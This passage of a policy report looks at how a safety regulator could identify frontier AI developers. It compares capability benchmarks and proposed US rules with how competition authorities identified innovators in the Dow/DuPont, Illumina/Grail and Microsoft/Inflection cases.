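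A model's general ability is also a poor guide to the specific dangers it poses. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered only about a fifth of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. But it scored 43.8 percent on Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which uses practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialties. A general threshold of, say, 30 percent on Humanity's Last Exam would have missed a model that outperformed experts in a sensitive field.

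Tests of specific dangers are therefore a better basis for Warner's definition than a general index, but they still measure only part of the risk. Answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than helping a novice solve them in the lab, so a regulator would need further evidence to know how much a model that answers well could help a novice.

### Developers without a score

Outsiders can't benchmark a model they can't use. The America First Policy Institute estimates that unreleased models at the top companies were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. At the usual rate, scores on the Epoch index rise only about 2.3 points in two months. But the most capable model may be the first to develop a dangerous ability.

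The institute reads Executive Order 14409 as applying only to models that a company plans to release. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but it is unclear whether the government may test them at that stage. Warner's bill requires access 21 days before a model enters commerce, so a company that used its best model only internally would not have to provide access to it. Evaluators with access inside a company could score such a model.

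The institute wants top companies to disclose any model that equals or exceeds their own best model on the classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development. This would work well for OpenAI or Anthropic. To apply it more widely, the government would first have to decide which companies count as "top", and it could not use benchmark scores to judge a lab that has released nothing. The institute itself cites Safe Superintelligence as a developer whose work the government cannot see.

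Moonshot AI falls outside the executive order's framework because the framework excludes open models and depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Warner's bill has no exemption for open weights, but a Beijing company is unlikely to give its model to the NSA three weeks early, and the fines would be hard to collect. The bill also doesn't define "provider", so it is unclear whether an American company that hosts one of Moonshot's Kimi models would have to provide the access instead.

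The executive order's scheme is voluntary, even for American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out or officials define the criteria too narrowly.

A capability test handles Amazon's case best. Amazon's retail sales and data centers are irrelevant under both measures. If its models are well behind the leaders, they should fall outside the order's "state-of-the-art" category. Warner's bill would still cover a model that was a year behind but good enough at a dangerous task, which is the right result if the aim is to prevent harm.

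### Who should write the definition

Congress could put a capability threshold in a statute or tell an agency to set one. LawAI explains that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency has more expertise and can change its rules more easily. The certainty of a statute is less valuable if the way it measures capability quickly becomes obsolete.

American export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

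Agencies can be slow too. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them and wait at least another 30 days before the final version takes effect. The process can take several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. If a revision took a year, the best models would gain about 14 points on the Epoch index before it was done. Congress can shorten the process by limiting the comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule.

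An agency's definition also has to survive in court. Until 2024, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2011, a court upheld an Energy Department rule that treated motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now decide which reading was better. An agency's definition is still safe if Congress has explicitly told the agency to define the term.

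Warner's bill instructs the board to determine which capabilities constitute high levels of performance, but does not say that the board's determination binds companies. A developer facing fines could argue that its model fell outside the statute's wording, whatever the board had decided. Adding one sentence to make the determination binding would settle the matter.

A court might also block an agency from changing its metric. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political significance. LawAI imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of AI. A court might reject the change even if the law let the agency set "technical conditions". Congress could avoid this by authorizing capability tests from the start, even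 if it expected the agency to begin with compute.

An executive order avoids most of these obstacles. Because the scheme under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, the NSA can change the threshold without a public rulemaking. The next president can also abolish the scheme in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order. A statute could keep much of this flexibility by listing the dangerous abilities and requiring an agency to update the tests every year. The agency could keep the test questions secret but publish the passing scores and testing conditions, so that developers who were never invited to a White House briefing could find out whether their models met the threshold.

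## Dow/DuPont: mapping who innovates in an industry

Most of the safety-law tests rely on one or two fixed measures, whereas competition authorities check several kinds of imperfect evidence against one another. The European Commission did this at unusual length in 2017, when it reviewed the merger of the American chemical companies Dow and DuPont (case M.7932).

Dow had sales of about €46 billion in 2015 and DuPont about €23 billion, according to the European Commission's official summary of its decision, published in Polish as *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2017). Both made pesticides, among many other things. The Commission had to decide whether the merger would leave too few firms inventing new pesticides.

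Market shares could not settle that. Petit (2018) notes in *Innovation Competition, Unilateral Effects and Merger Control Policy* that the Commission's 2004 guidelines already took account of small firms with promising pipelines. DuPont had 80 to 90 percent of the market for ionomers, a type of polymer, and Dow had at most 5 percent. The Commission still found in its Dow/DuPont decision that Dow put real pressure on DuPont and might have put on more without the merger.

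### Research before there are products

A pesticide contains an active ingredient, the chemical that kills the weed, insect or fungus. Firms find new ones by screening large sets of molecules. Petit reports the Commission's estimate that discovery takes at least three to four years and development at least another five to six. During development, firms test the ingredient's safety and effectiveness and try it in different mixtures. Regulators then have to approve the finished product. Any new ingredient that would reach farmers before 2025 therefore had to be in a firm's laboratory by the time of the decision.

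The Commission wanted to examine competition during those early years. It treated innovation as an input to the markets in which firms license active ingredients and sell pesticides, rather than as a market in its own right. It called the fields in which researchers compete "innovation spaces". Each groups several combinations of crops and pests, such as the broadleaf weeds that grow among different crops. An ingredient discovered in one of these spaces may be used in several products that farmers would not substitute for one another.

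This works because pesticide researchers set discovery targets based on the most important crops and pests, so an authority can find out which firms have the same target. The Commission's basic unit for this was the "line of research", which economists at the consultancy AlixPartners (2018) describe as the scientists, patents, equipment and classes of chemicals that a firm devotes to one discovery target. A firm can have a strong line of research without a product, or even a molecule that it expects to sell.

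The Commission then asked which firms in the whole industry could discover and develop new active ingredients, and which of them were competing in each innovation space. At the industry level it found only five that were active worldwide at every stage from discovery to sales: BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont and Syngenta. AlixPartners explain that every stage was required because a firm that sells pesticides learns what farmers need, and because worldwide sales pay for the research.

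The requirement excluded some well-known companies. The Commission decided that Monsanto, Sumitomo and FMC lacked comparable capabilities or incentives in pesticides. Dow had described the industry very differently to the US Senate. Writing for the company in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Hassinger (2016) said that 24 firms outside the six largest had introduced more than 50 new active ingredients in 15 years.

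Both descriptions can be true. Fifty ingredients among 24 firms is about two each, or roughly one every seven years, and a simple count gives a minor ingredient the same weight as a best-seller. Still, Dow's figure shows how much an authority's list of innovators would depend on its entry requirement. About 30 firms qualify if they only need to have launched something new, but only five do if they must be able to do everything, everywhere.

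The Commission thought each space probably had fewer than five comparable rivals, because the firms had different strengths. The evidence at this level was weaker. AlixPartners point out that the published figures on concentration within spaces recorded which firms had sales in a product area in individual European countries, rather than measuring research directly. Such sales figures are close to the kind of evidence the concept of an innovation space was meant to replace.

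### Spending, staff and past launches

The Commission also noted that the number of companies doing pesticide discovery in the US and Europe had fallen from 51 in 1960 to 40 in 1980, 17 in 1990, 12 in 2000 and six in 2010. The largest firms were spending a smaller share of their revenue on research than before, and the number of active ingredients in development fell between 2000 and 2013. The Commission concluded that earlier mergers had probably harmed innovation.

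AlixPartners did not find this compelling, because regulation became stricter over the same period and made each new ingredient more expensive. They are right that the trend can't show which of the two causes was responsible. But it is good evidence that firms had been leaving discovery for half a century and too few had entered to replace them, which is more useful for identifying innovators than knowing the cause.

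Dow and DuPont argued that they ranked only fourth and fifth in the world, both in sales and in research spending. The Commission replied that both companies, especially DuPont, were more important innovators than their shares of either suggested. Relying on a spending threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act would also have understated their importance, though a low enough threshold would have covered all five firms.

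Past launches and current pipelines supported the Commission's view. DuPont had the very successful insecticide Rynaxypyr, and many of the herbicides it was developing exceeded industry standards. Dow had a competing group of insecticides and was about to launch two promising herbicides, Arylex and Rinskor. In the rivals' pipelines, the Commission found no herbicide likely to shift competition in their favor and no insecticide that could become a best-seller.

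The pipeline evidence also raised concerns that the Commission later dropped. Its formal objections had relied on products that the two companies were developing against fungi in cereals, and on a DuPont product against nematodes, small worms that attack crops. After the companies submitted further evidence, the Commission accepted that both were very small suppliers of cereal fungicides, and that their nematode products overlapped in only a negligible part of the market. Besides listing who is working on what, someone therefore has to judge whether each project matters.

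### Weighting patents

Patents gave the Commission a way to compare firms at the discovery stage, before there were products to compare. A plain count is easy to make but treats every patent alike. A better measure also considers how often later patents cite each one, since inventors tend to build on important work. The simplest version multiplies the number of patents by their average quality:

score = number of patents × average quality

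Suppose two firms have the following portfolios, on a scale where 1 is the average quality for the field.

| | Patents | Share of patents | Average quality | Score | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 25% | 3 | 300 | 67% |
| Firm B | 300 | 75% | 0.5 | 150 | 33% |

Firm A has a third as many patents as Firm B but twice the score, so an authority that counted patents would treat A as the minor rival.

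Something similar happened in the case. Dow and DuPont calculated that together they had 20 to 30 percent of all patent applications from 1990 to 2015, which put them behind Bayer and BASF. The Commission started in 2000 instead, to get a more recent picture, and left out patents on mixtures in order to concentrate on new active ingredients. It then took the top 10 percent and top 25 percent of patents and counted citations from other companies, which prevents a firm from raising its score by citing itself. On these measures the merging companies' combined share in herbicides and insecticides ranged from 40–50 percent to 60–70 percent. (The published decision gives ranges to protect confidential data.)

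BASF was ahead of Dow and DuPont in the two companies' own count, but it had at most 5 percent of the high-quality patents in herbicides and insecticides. The Commission therefore seems to have treated BASF as a weak competitor in those two areas, even though it considered it one of the five global innovators.

The figures differ partly because the companies' figure covered all pesticides, while the Commission's highest figures were for particular types. In fungicides, the combined share was still only 20 to 30 percent. The Commission had a sensible reason for each of its choices, but an authority that can choose the period, the category and the quality cutoff after seeing the data has a lot of freedom, and a company that the result counts against will point this out. A safety regulator using such a measure should publish its choices before it sees the data.

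The LexisNexis announcement *Merger Deals Increasingly Scrutinized Using Patent Analysis* (2018) credits a commercial quality measure called Technology Relevance with identifying the problem areas "with unprecedented precision". LexisNexis was promoting the product. The Commission was more cautious, acknowledging that companies have different patenting strategies and writing only that a portfolio "can be a metric" of strength in discovery. Citations also take years to accumulate, so they show where a firm was strong some time ago. This lag matters little when research takes a decade, but it would matter a lot in AI, where patents may be a poor guide anyway.

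### Company plans and outside opinions

Internal documents seem to have been the most important evidence. The Commission compared the merged business's planned research budget, staff numbers and target for new active ingredients with what the two companies would have had separately. The published decision omits the results, but the companies had already told investors that they would cut "duplicative R&D programs", including in chemical discovery. Giulio Federico, a Commission economist speaking in a personal capacity, said that the planned research cuts were especially important at the start of the case.

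Such documents are persuasive because managers write them to run the business. They become somewhat less persuasive once managers know what an authority is looking for, and the Commission took into account whether a plan dated from before or after it raised its concerns.

The theory had less support outside the Commission. AlixPartners report that only about a quarter of the customers the Commission contacted expected the merged company to bring out fewer active ingredients than the two would have separately. A larger share of competitors expected a decline, but rivals have their own reasons for opposing a merger. The Commission went ahead with the theory despite the customers' answers. That was defensible, since customers seem better at judging a firm's current products than its research. A distributor knows which products sell but usually has little idea what a supplier will stop researching.

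### The predicted harm and the remedy

The Commission's theory of harm depends on who loses when a new product succeeds. Suppose DuPont can develop an insecticide for €60 million that will earn €100 million, half of it by taking sales from Dow. As an independent company, DuPont gains €40 million and goes ahead. After the merger, the €50 million taken from Dow is the merged company's own money:

100 − 50 − 60 = −10

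The project now loses €10 million, so the merged company drops it, even though farmers would have preferred the new product.

The Commission expected the merger to reduce innovation in two ways. The merged company would soon stop, delay or redirect some overlapping projects, and over the longer term it would try to discover fewer active ingredients than the two companies would have separately. The Commission thought the long-term effect was likely to be much larger. It did not expect BASF, Bayer and Syngenta to make up the difference, because they had other strengths, limited capacity and little reason to compete more aggressively. Nine member states on the advisory committee agreed that the merger would harm innovation, according to the committee's published opinion.

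To get approval, Dow and DuPont agreed to sell a large part of DuPont's pesticide business to a single buyer. The sale covered almost all of DuPont's worldwide pesticide research organization, including 400 to 500 research staff, the Stine discovery center, 14 field and development sites, the patents and the library of chemical compounds. It also included every herbicide and insecticide in the pipeline, and the fungicides still at the discovery stage. AlixPartners describe this as the first time the Commission had made a company sell its global research facilities after investigating competition in innovation.

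That list is a practical definition of innovation capability. The Commission could have ordered the sale of a few overlapping projects, but a buyer with only those would have had nothing to replace them with when they ended. The actual buyer was FMC, one of the companies the Commission had judged not comparable to the five. The European Commission's *Case M.8435* (2017) records the July 2017 decision on the purchase, four months after the main ruling. A firm could evidently move up a category by buying the right laboratory, so any list of serious innovators has to change when such assets are sold.

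### The dispute over the theory

Lawyers and economists argued about the decision for years. Petit objected in *Innovation competition and merger policy* that the Commission had found harm without defining a market where it would occur. In earlier cases, the Commission had looked at existing or pipeline products. When General Electric bought Alstom's turbine business, for example, the Commission identified the products that GE planned to discontinue. In Dow/DuPont, it admitted that it might not be able to identify which projects the merged company would drop.

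The Commission's answer was that discovery is uncertain even for the firms doing it. A numerical example shows why this need not be fatal. Suppose the companies have ten overlapping pairs of projects, and there is a 30 percent chance that the merged company will drop a project from any given pair. If those chances are independent, the probability that it drops at least one project is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

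The authority can be 97 percent sure that at least one project will be cut without identifying any project that is more likely than not to be cut. The argument fails if the 30 percent figure is a guess, which is why the companies' own plans for cuts mattered so much.

Todino, van de Walle and Stoican (2018) made a related objection in *EU Merger Control and Harm to Innovation*. They argued that the Commission had moved from asking what would happen to particular pipeline products to relying on a general loss of innovation, which would bring it into conflict with the rule that an authority must show what a merger will cause. They also accused it of a double standard. The Commission rejected the companies' claim that combining their research would make it more efficient, saying they hadn't proved that the gains were verifiable, specific to the merger and likely to reach customers, but it never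 had to estimate the size of the harm it predicted.

On causation, the Commission replied that the loss of overlapping projects would be an immediate effect of the merger, not something that might happen in 10 or 15 years. This is a fairly good answer for the short-term harm but less convincing for the long-term harm, which the Commission considered larger. The US Department of Justice worked closely with the Commission on the merger but did not find a basis for a similar conclusion about innovation in the United States. AlixPartners could not tell whether the facts or the analysis differed.

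Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether concentration helps or hurts innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought large firms had more ability and reason to invest in research, while Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from a product that replaces its own. The Commission's chief economist, Tommaso Valletti, took Arrow's side on mergers in a talk covered by ProMarket's *Mergers Are Bad for Innovation* (2017). Petit complains that Valletti presented a new model in which merging firms "always" reduce their research. The consultancy RBB's *An innovative leap into the theoretical abyss* (2017) also disputed the model, and called the Commission's concern much broader and more speculative than those it raised in other recent mergers.

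In the decision itself, the Commission made the narrower claim that Arrow's argument applied to pesticides because of specific features of the industry. It argued that customers switch to better products, and that strong patents already let inventors keep most of the profit, so a merger would add little protection against imitators. It also argued that most pesticide research leads to new products rather than cheaper production methods, which a larger firm could apply to more output. The companies cited research in which innovation rises as competition weakens, up to a point, but the Commission's economists replied that this result came from a specific theoretical model that didn't fit mergers.

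Petit also thinks the theory ignores how companies organize research. Laboratories are hard to close quickly, a merged firm might move its scientists to a neglected pest where they would do more good, and separate divisions of one company can still compete. In the earlier example, farmers might be better off if the merged company spent the €60 million on a disease nobody was working on. Petit is right that the theory overlooks redirected research. The other two points are weaker in this case because the companies had told investors they intended to remove duplicate programs.

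Landman (2021), in *Response to CMA Consultation Regarding Merger Assessment Guidelines*, criticized the decision from the other side, arguing that it contained nothing new. On this view, a "discovery target" is just a product that doesn't exist yet, so an innovation space is a broadly defined future market. American authorities claimed in the 1990s to protect "innovation markets", but Landman shows that they too were protecting competition between expected products, or stopping firms from combining patents that would keep others out. The real difference between cases is how much uncertainty an authority will accept when it predicts those products.

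Landman's reading fits the Commission's work on individual spaces, where it compared particular lines of research and early products. It fits the industry-level finding less well, because the Commission identified five firms by what they were able to do, and the remedy transferred a whole research organization, including its capacity to find things nobody had thought of yet. Kerber (2018), in *Dow/DuPont*, welcomed the decision as a step toward a framework designed for innovation.

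Patents are the evidence that outsiders can most easily examine. Wilson (2019), in *Innovation Effects in Dow/DuPont*, used a separate patent analysis to explore whether and how far the two companies competed in the relevant innovation spaces. Outsiders cannot do the same with the internal documents because the Commission removed so much of them from the published decision.

Most of this dispute is about how a merger affects innovation, which a safety regulator doesn't need to know. The regulator needs only the earlier steps, in which the Commission identified who could produce something new. Petit's and Todino's objections hardly apply to those steps. Landman's does, because a regulator that covers a lab for what it may build next must also decide how much uncertainty to accept in its predictions.

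### Bayer/Monsanto

The Commission used the method again in March 2018, when it approved Bayer's $63 billion purchase of Monsanto subject to large divestments. Landman notes that it repeated its definition of innovation spaces almost word for word and reviewed the companies' patents. A Commission brief on the case describes likely harm to innovation in several markets for seeds, genetic traits, pesticides and digital farming.

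A year earlier the Commission had left Monsanto off its list of the main pesticide innovators. This is consistent with the Bayer case, much of which was about other fields, and it shows that a firm can be at the front in one area of research and well behind in a neighboring one. Between the two cases, the state-owned Chinese company ChemChina bought Syngenta. The Commission cleared that deal in April 2017 without raising innovation concerns in pesticides, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Bayer Monsanto EC continues aggressive divestments to address concerns* (2018). Syngenta was one of the five global innovators but ChemChina was not, so the deal left their number unchanged. The EU's 2026 merger guidelines turned this kind of count into a general rule of thumb.

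### What the method needed from the industry

Pesticide research suited this method unusually well. The research is slow, so a list of projects remains useful for years. Regulators must approve each product, so firms go through recognizable stages. Firms patent their discoveries, and very few new firms enter. An authority that misses a small laboratory in such an industry will probably have years to notice it before it sells anything.

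Even so, the list was soon out of date. Within about 18 months of the decision, FMC had bought DuPont's laboratories, Bayer owned Monsanto, and Dow and DuPont had merged. Their agricultural business became Corteva, which now plans to separate its seed and pesticide businesses, according to the Purdue Agribusiness Review (2026).

The work also required legal power and took nine months from the formal notification. The Commission obtained confidential business plans from the merging companies and their rivals, and had difficult exchanges with Dow and DuPont over data. The two companies had a strong reason to cooperate because they could not complete the merger without approval. An AI lab training its next model is not waiting for approval, so a safety regulator would need a statutory power to demand the same kind of documents.

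## Illumina/Grail: identifying rivals before they have products

In Dow/DuPont, the European Commission could check its view of the companies' research against decades of product launches. Competition authorities had no such history when Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed in September 2020 to buy Grail for $8 billion. Grail was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer at once. Nobody was selling such a test in the United States yet, but several companies were working on one, and they depended on Illumina's machines.

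The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission both tried to stop the deal, so each had to decide which companies were Grail's rivals. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for either, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *Procedures in Illumina/GRAIL* (2022).

### Why it mattered who the rivals were

American doctors have standard screening tests for only five types of cancer, and more than half of cancers in the country are diagnosed at stage III or IV. A multi-cancer test looks for traces that tumors release into the blood, often fragments of DNA. Tumor fragments are rare among those from healthy cells, so a laboratory has to read a very large number per patient, accurately and cheaply. The FTC found that only Illumina sold machines good enough for this.

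Illumina had created Grail in 2016 and later cut its stake to about 12 percent. Buying back the rest gave it a stronger reason to obstruct Grail's rivals, for example by raising their prices or delaying repairs. Suppose Illumina earns $100 on the supplies for any company's test, and Grail earns another $300 on each test it sells. When a rival loses a sale, Illumina loses $100. If the patient takes Grail's test instead, Illumina gets the $100 back, plus its share of Grail's $300. If d is the fraction of lost sales that go to Grail, obstruction pays when

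d × (100 + share × 300) > 100

With a 12 percent share, d has to exceed about 74 percent, but with full ownership it only has to exceed 25 percent. These figures are invented and leave out a royalty that Grail owed Illumina, but they show why the two sides argued so much about the rivals. If the other tests would never compete with Grail's, d would be close to zero and Illumina would have nothing to gain.

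### A market that includes research

The FTC explained its reasoning in a March 2023 opinion by its chair, Lina Khan. The public version accompanies Illumina and GRAIL's *Petition for Review* (2023), in which the companies asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision.

Authorities often define a market by asking whether a single company that sold all the products in it could profitably raise prices by a small amount. Answering that takes data on how customers respond to prices, and there are none for products that nobody sells. The FTC instead used a list of practical signs from *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 Supreme Court case, and found four of them:

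- Multi-cancer tests had distinctive characteristics and uses, because they look for several cancers in people without symptoms.
- They had distinct customers. Developers planned to sell them through family doctors, whereas companies sell tests for diagnosed patients to cancer specialists.
- They needed distinct prices, low enough for mass screening.
- The industry itself treated them as a separate field.

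On this basis the FTC defined the market as the research, development and commercialization of multi-cancer tests in the United States. This market was narrower than the innovation spaces in Dow/DuPont because all the research was aimed at one kind of product.

The companies objected that nobody knew what the unfinished tests would be like, or whether doctors would see them as substitutes for Grail's. They cited the 2001 *Microsoft* ruling, in which an appeals court counted only substitutes that could hold down prices in the reasonably foreseeable future. The FTC replied that test developers were already competing in research, and that limiting the market to finished products would hide any threat to that competition.

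This reply is somewhat circular, because the FTC defined the market by the harm it was looking for. But a market of finished tests would have been a worse choice. It would have contained only Grail's test, so Illumina could have obstructed every other developer without reducing competition in that market.

### Seven rivals at very different stages

The opinion describes seven developers besides Grail and withholds the name of one. The table shows what is publicly known about the other six around the time of the trial, which began in August 2021.

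| Developer | Progress toward a multi-cancer test |
|---|---|
| Grail | On sale since April 2021 for $949, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); a study of 6,600 people under way and a trial of 140,000 starting in Britain |
| Exact Sciences | Had bought the developer Thrive, whose test had been through a study of 10,000 women |
| Guardant | Running a trial for colorectal cancer only, with plans to add other cancers |
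| Freenome | Working on a colorectal test first |
| Singlera | A small early study in China covering five cancers; no American trial designed |
| Helio | Had run trials only for liver cancer |
| Natera | Sold a test that monitors patients after cancer treatment; details of its screening work are secret |

Grail sold its test without FDA approval, which American law allowed for tests that a laboratory had developed and ran itself. Approval requires large trials, but Medicare will not pay for an unapproved test, and few developers can reach a mass market without insurance coverage.

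MLex's *Illumina-Grail's EU veto sees return of the innovation theory of harm* reports that the European Commission's list included Exact, Guardant, Qiagen and Delfi, among others. Only Exact and Guardant appear by name on both authorities' public lists.

### How the FTC built its list

Grail already had a competitive-intelligence team that rated other developers on their technology, clinical studies and commercial capabilities. A presentation on threats to Grail's test put Exact, Thrive, Guardant, Singlera and Freenome in the "Top Tier". In 2020 Grail also set up a "Thrive Red Team" to study that company's strategy and recommend responses. The FTC argued that such documents would make no sense unless Grail expected the other tests to become substitutes for its own.

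The number of rivals depended heavily on what counted as a rival. In 2017 Illumina's chief executive told investors there were more than 70 companies in liquid biopsy, the wider field of cancer tests that use blood or other fluids. In a 2020 filing, Grail defined competitors as companies that had said they were developing tests to detect cancer. Grail's intelligence team picked out six front runners in early detection. Grail named Helio's predecessor as a competitor in the filing, but the team left that company out of its top tier.

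Rivals' testimony supported the FTC too. Exact's managers called Grail their principal rival and said the two companies competed for a small pool of specialized scientists. Guardant considered Grail its "most formidable" competitor. The witnesses had a stake in the outcome because their companies bought from Illumina and feared worse treatment, but Exact had also described Grail as its most direct competitor in an internal email.

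Some of the evidence suggested that the companies were not rivals. *Initial Decision* (Chappell, 2022), the ruling of the administrative judge who first heard the case, cites an email in which Freenome's chief executive told Grail's that he did not see the companies as competitors. He later testified that as a patient he would take both tests. Grail had nonetheless put Freenome in its top tier. Grail's witnesses said they did not expect the colorectal tests from Freenome and Guardant to compete with Grail's. An authority that asked only one company in each pair could have misjudged whether the two were rivals.

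Illumina supplied all the competitors, so it could also see much of their progress. A customer that started buying more chemicals might be beginning a clinical trial or preparing to launch, and Illumina could compare the customer's orders with its website and regulatory filings. The FTC considered this knowledge dangerous because it would help Illumina choose which rivals to obstruct. The same knowledge would be equally useful to an authority that wanted to know who was making progress.

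The FTC refused to consider some later evidence. In January 2023 the heads of Exact and Natera discussed their plans at an investor conference, and Illumina and Grail asked to add the transcripts to the record. Illumina and Grail said the transcripts showed that Natera was spending only $5 million a year on early detection and had not decided whether to develop a multi-cancer test. The FTC said that its lawyers would have no chance to cross-examine the speakers, and that the statements would not change its analysis. The first reason is fair under trial rules. The second is harder to accept, because it is doubtful that a company is competing to develop a test if it has not decided whether to develop one.

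### How far behind can a rival be?

Chappell ruled for the companies in September 2022, but he agreed with the FTC's lawyers about the market. He found that the developers were already competing, and compared them to runners on one racetrack, some further along than others. He dismissed the case because he thought most were too far behind for Illumina to gain by obstructing them.

Chappell estimated that most of the rivals were five to seven years from launching any multi-cancer test, and that most of their tests would cover only one or a few cancers. Singlera expected to need at least seven to ten years before it could apply for FDA approval. Chappell read the law as requiring probable and imminent harm, and he found none.

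The FTC's commissioners, who can overrule the agency's administrative judge, disagreed with the judge on several points. Grail advertised a test for more than 50 cancers, but among people without symptoms it had been shown to find only seven types. A rival whose test covered fewer cancers could still win customers with a lower price. The developers' different methods, such as looking for altered DNA or for proteins, were part of the competition because nobody knew which would work best. And if Illumina denied a rival what it needed for research, it could prevent a better test that the rival might have sold later.

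These arguments are strong for Exact, which had completed a large study and was spending heavily, but much weaker for Helio. Research competition can exist years before launch, as the FTC said, but that does not mean every company with a plan contributes to it. The opinion would have been more convincing if it had ranked the seven developers by how much each mattered.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion to the FTC's when it prohibited the deal in September 2022. Its press release, *Mergers*, describes an "innovation race" between Grail and its rivals. The law firm Willkie (2022) notes that the Commission expected similar tests to compete with Grail's in the "near future", even though the outcome of the race was uncertain.

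### What the courts decided

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's market definition in December 2023. Simpson Thacher's *Fifth Circuit Decision in Illumina Grail Provides Much Needed Boost* (2023) says the court approved the use of the *Brown Shoe* signs and found substantial evidence for the FTC's decision. Under the substantial-evidence standard, a court asks whether the evidence could reasonably support a finding, so the judges did not make their own list of serious rivals.

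The court sent the case back because the FTC had judged Illumina's proposed fix by too strict a standard. Illumina had offered its American customers a 12-year contract that promised them the same products and prices that Grail got. The FTC had wanted proof that this would restore the competition that existed before the merger. The court held that Illumina had to show only that the offer reduced the harm enough to make a substantial loss of competition unlikely. Within days, Illumina agreed to sell Grail, so the FTC never applied the corrected standard.

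The European case failed for a different reason. EU merger law mostly uses companies' turnover to decide which deals the Commission reviews. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the deal fell below every EU and national threshold (Cleary Gottlieb, *Illumina/GRAIL*, 2022). The Commission had taken the case because several member states asked it to.

In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that states could not refer a deal to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves. The court annulled the Commission's acceptance of the case for lack of jurisdiction and did not decide whether the Commission had been right about the race. Three days later the Commission withdrew the prohibition and its other rulings on the deal (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024).

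### Checking the forecast

At least two of the named rivals have since reached the market. Exact began selling a multi-cancer test called Cancerguard in September 2025, and Guardant made multi-cancer results available nationwide through its Shield blood test the following month. Neither test had FDA approval for multi-cancer screening. Exact and Guardant were the two companies that both authorities had named publicly.

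The launches came about four years after the trial began and three years after the European Commission predicted competition in the "near future". Three years is long for the "near future", though reasonable for a medical test. Chappell's estimate of five to seven years looks slightly too long for these two, but he applied it only to most of the developers. The FTC had avoided the problem by saying that its case did not depend on launch dates.

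Companies' own statements were an unreliable guide to their plans. In January 2023 Exact's chief executive told investors that the company would probably not launch its test without FDA approval, but it launched the test without approval less than three years later. Grail's intelligence team had done better in July 2020, when it suspected that Thrive might not launch early in 2021 and would concentrate on FDA approval first. Thrive's test was still not on sale when the trial began.

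Two launches are too few to judge the whole list. They don't show that Singlera or Helio belonged on it, and any long enough list will include some companies that succeed. Judging the list properly would require counting the named developers that gave up and the companies that launched a test though no authority had named them. The wider field had 70 or more companies, so there were many that the authorities could have missed.

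The authorities identified at least two real entrants years before they had products, but nobody predicted very well when or how they would reach the market. Errors about dates matter less if a safety regulator imposes light duties early, such as registration, and waits for firmer evidence before requiring more burdensome ones.

### Finding a company without sales

Grail resembled Safe Superintelligence in having no product on the market, although by September 2020 it had raised $1.9 billion and employed more than 400 people. The authorities could still see its importance from its funding, its clinical studies and the attention its rivals paid to it.

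The European case shows that such evidence is not enough if the law applies a sales test first. The Commission understood that Grail was a leading developer, but the turnover thresholds kept the deal outside its normal powers, and the attempt to get around them failed. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test could likewise keep a lab without sales out of the large tier, however much a regulator knew about it.

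The FTC's order against Illumina contained a better model. For ten years, Illumina would have needed permission to buy a stake in any business that had developed, marketed or sold multi-cancer tests in the previous 12 months, or "had plans to". This wording covers a company as soon as it decides to enter the field and sets no minimum for sales. But a company can easily hide its plans, and may not be sure whether it has any.

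Cancer-test developers could not hide for long, because they had to recruit thousands of volunteers and publish results that would persuade doctors. An AI lab can train a model without doing either, but it has to buy or rent computing power. Its suppliers may be able to see that it is preparing a large training run, much as Illumina could infer a clinical trial from a customer's orders.

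## Microsoft/Inflection: asking the market whether an AI lab matters

After Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a two-year-old American company, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to judge whether Inflection had been an important competitor, much as the FTC had to judge cancer-test developers. In September 2024 the CMA decided that it had not, although ten months earlier Inflection had called its new model the second most capable in the world.

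### Hiring a team as a merger

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own foundation models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot it promoted as emotionally intelligent. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports that Microsoft hired almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.

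Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It increased a credit line to Inflection, agreed to lend back some of the former staff during a transition, and gained access to computing clusters. The CMA removed the prices and the number of employees from the published text.

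UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. The law does not cover "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a company could buy or hire on the open market. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by recruiting people separately, and whether any extra value came from the team having worked together at Inflection.

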